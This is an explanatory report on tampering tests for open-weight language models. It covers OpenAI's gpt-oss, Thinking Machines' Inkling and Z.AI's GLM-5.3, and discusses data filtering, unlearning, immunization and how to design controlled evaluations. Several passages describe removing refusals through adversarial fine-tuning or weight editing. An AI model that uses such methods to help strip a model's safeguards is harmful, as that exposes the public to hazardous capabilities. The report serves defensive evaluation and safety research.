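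The test also shows that the resistance condition depends heavily on how harm is measured. gpt-oss failed completely if harm means complying with dangerous requests, but it seems to have passed if harm means reaching OpenAI's High level in biology. Its documentation mentions no training meant to resist tampering. A model can pass such a test because it has a strong defence or because it was not capable enough to begin with. As models improve, only a defence could keep them below a fixed threshold. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open-weight models may eventually reach the High level. They suggest that continued safe release will probably need new methods, such as preventing users from training a model for certain tasks, which is the aim of immunization.

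The study also provides some evidence about filtering. OpenAI had halved the biology data for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, which performed about as well on general tests. Wallace and colleagues removed o4-mini's refusals and found that the two models also did about equally well on biology. They concluded that using less biology data had no substantial effect.

This is compatible with the strong results in *Deep Ignorance*, whose filters aimed to remove nearly all text on the hazardous subject, because halving a dataset leaves most of its knowledge in place. If OpenAI had dropped documents at random, a fact that appeared in five of them would have had a 97 per cent chance of remaining in at least one. The comparison also concerns the reduction in general biology data, so it gives little information about the separate filter for hazardous text.

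### What other developers report

For *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), Casper, O'Brien and colleagues searched the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models or model families for safeguards. Each came from a different organization and was released between January and October 2025. Documentation for six of the ten mentioned curating data for safety, sometimes in only a sentence or two, and some of those passages concerned later safety training rather than pretraining. None mentioned training for tamper resistance. Casper and colleagues caution that a developer may use a technique without reporting it.

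As far as Casper and colleagues knew, OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests done before release. Meanwhile, users had fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

Casper and colleagues also question whether the resistance achieved in research is enough to matter. Even if a model withstands thousands of fine-tuning steps, those steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. An attacker would also need training data, but they are unsure how much of an obstacle that is. If that obstacle is small, a defence that multiplies recovery time by ten may raise the cost of an attack from a few dollars to a few tens of dollars.

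At least one later developer, Thinking Machines Lab, has reported a fine-tuning test. It released the open-weight model Inkling on 15 July 2026, according to its *Inkling Model Card* (2026), and a smaller version two weeks later. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on subjects including hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The company found that the models gave no new help on these subjects and remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

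Thinking Machines gives no scores in that account. The attack it describes was narrower than OpenAI's because it removed refusals without separately training the models to improve at biology or cybersecurity. The result is therefore better evidence of what someone who wants an uncensored model could do than of what a well-funded team could do with its own data.

The company says that refusals cannot be a durable safeguard once the weights are public. It is interested in filtering pretraining data and in reducing dangerous knowledge after pretraining, but calls this an active research question. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, it invites researchers to use fine-tuning to test whether filtering reduces the help a model can give. Neither document presents unlearning, filtered pretraining or immunization as a safeguard in Inkling.

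### Recommendations for tampering tests

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) treat worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before releasing a frontier model, and want auditors to have full access to the weights and internal states. Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, wrote the framework with Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models.

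Under the framework, developers should also consider attacks other than fine-tuning, including pruning the model, merging it with another, compressing its weights and distilling it into a new network. They should repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the training data, training methods or tools available to the model. The framework sets no minimum number of updates or computing budget for the simulated attacker, so two developers could follow it and run tests of very different strength.

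Tse and colleagues argue that ordinary tests of a model's answers give only a lower bound on its worst behaviour, while simulated tampering gives a tighter upper bound. But simulated tampering also gives only a lower bound, because a better attack may elicit worse behaviour.

How much delay a defence must cause also depends on who might attack. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for people without those skills to download, so attackers need to break the defence only once. To protect against this, a developer should set the budget $T$ in the resistance condition to match the resources of the most capable team likely to publish a modified copy, which may be far more than an ordinary user would use.

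They recommend releasing the full weights only if the risk would remain acceptable after such modifications. For riskier models, they suggest staged release or access limited to vetted users. Their example is Z.AI's GLM-5.3, which security partners tested before the company published the weights in 2026. They mention safety evaluations of GLM-5.3 but do not say whether these included adversarial fine-tuning. Anthropic, a competitor that keeps its own weights private, later reported that editing the released weights removed most of the model's refusals, according to *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* in Tom's Hardware.

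Tse and colleagues describe filtering pretraining data as one of the most durable defences available, and say that current unlearning mostly hides knowledge. They also recommend comparing a release with models that people can already get. This comparison matters for immunization too, because if an equally capable undefended model is available, an attacker can use that one instead of trying to break the defence.

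Safeguards can also weaken by accident. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn companies that fine-tuning, merging or compressing an open-weight model can damage its built-in protections without hurting its performance on ordinary tasks (Help Net Security, *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, 2026). A company might therefore not notice the damage. Rosati and colleagues hope that obstructing training could prevent such accidents.

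### The missing controls

A released model usually has several safeguards, and a fine-tuning test measures the combined effect of those safeguards and the model's general ability. Fine-tuned gpt-oss may have done worse than experts at debugging protocols because OpenAI had filtered out facts it needed, because the attack used too little data, or because the model reasoned too poorly about experiments. The comparison with o4-mini cannot show which explanation is right, since the two models may differ in many ways besides their biology data.

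A matched control would be the same model trained without the safeguard and put through the same attack. O'Brien and colleagues could run this control for filtering because their models were fairly small. Pretraining a second copy of a frontier model would be very expensive, but a developer could run the experiment on a smaller model trained on the same data.

Modified models shared online are also a biased sample. Someone who removes a model's refusals may be happy to publish the result, but someone who restores a model's dangerous biological knowledge, or teaches it such knowledge, has good reason not to. The thousands of uncensored models are therefore strong evidence that refusals are easy to remove, but much weaker evidence about how hard it is to recover unlearned knowledge.

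An undefended control should take much less compute when the developer applies unlearning or immunization after pretraining, because that model already exists. The developer could attack both versions with the same search over data, learning rates and optimizers, and publish how much longer the defended one lasted. This would measure the delay the defence adds in a model people use.
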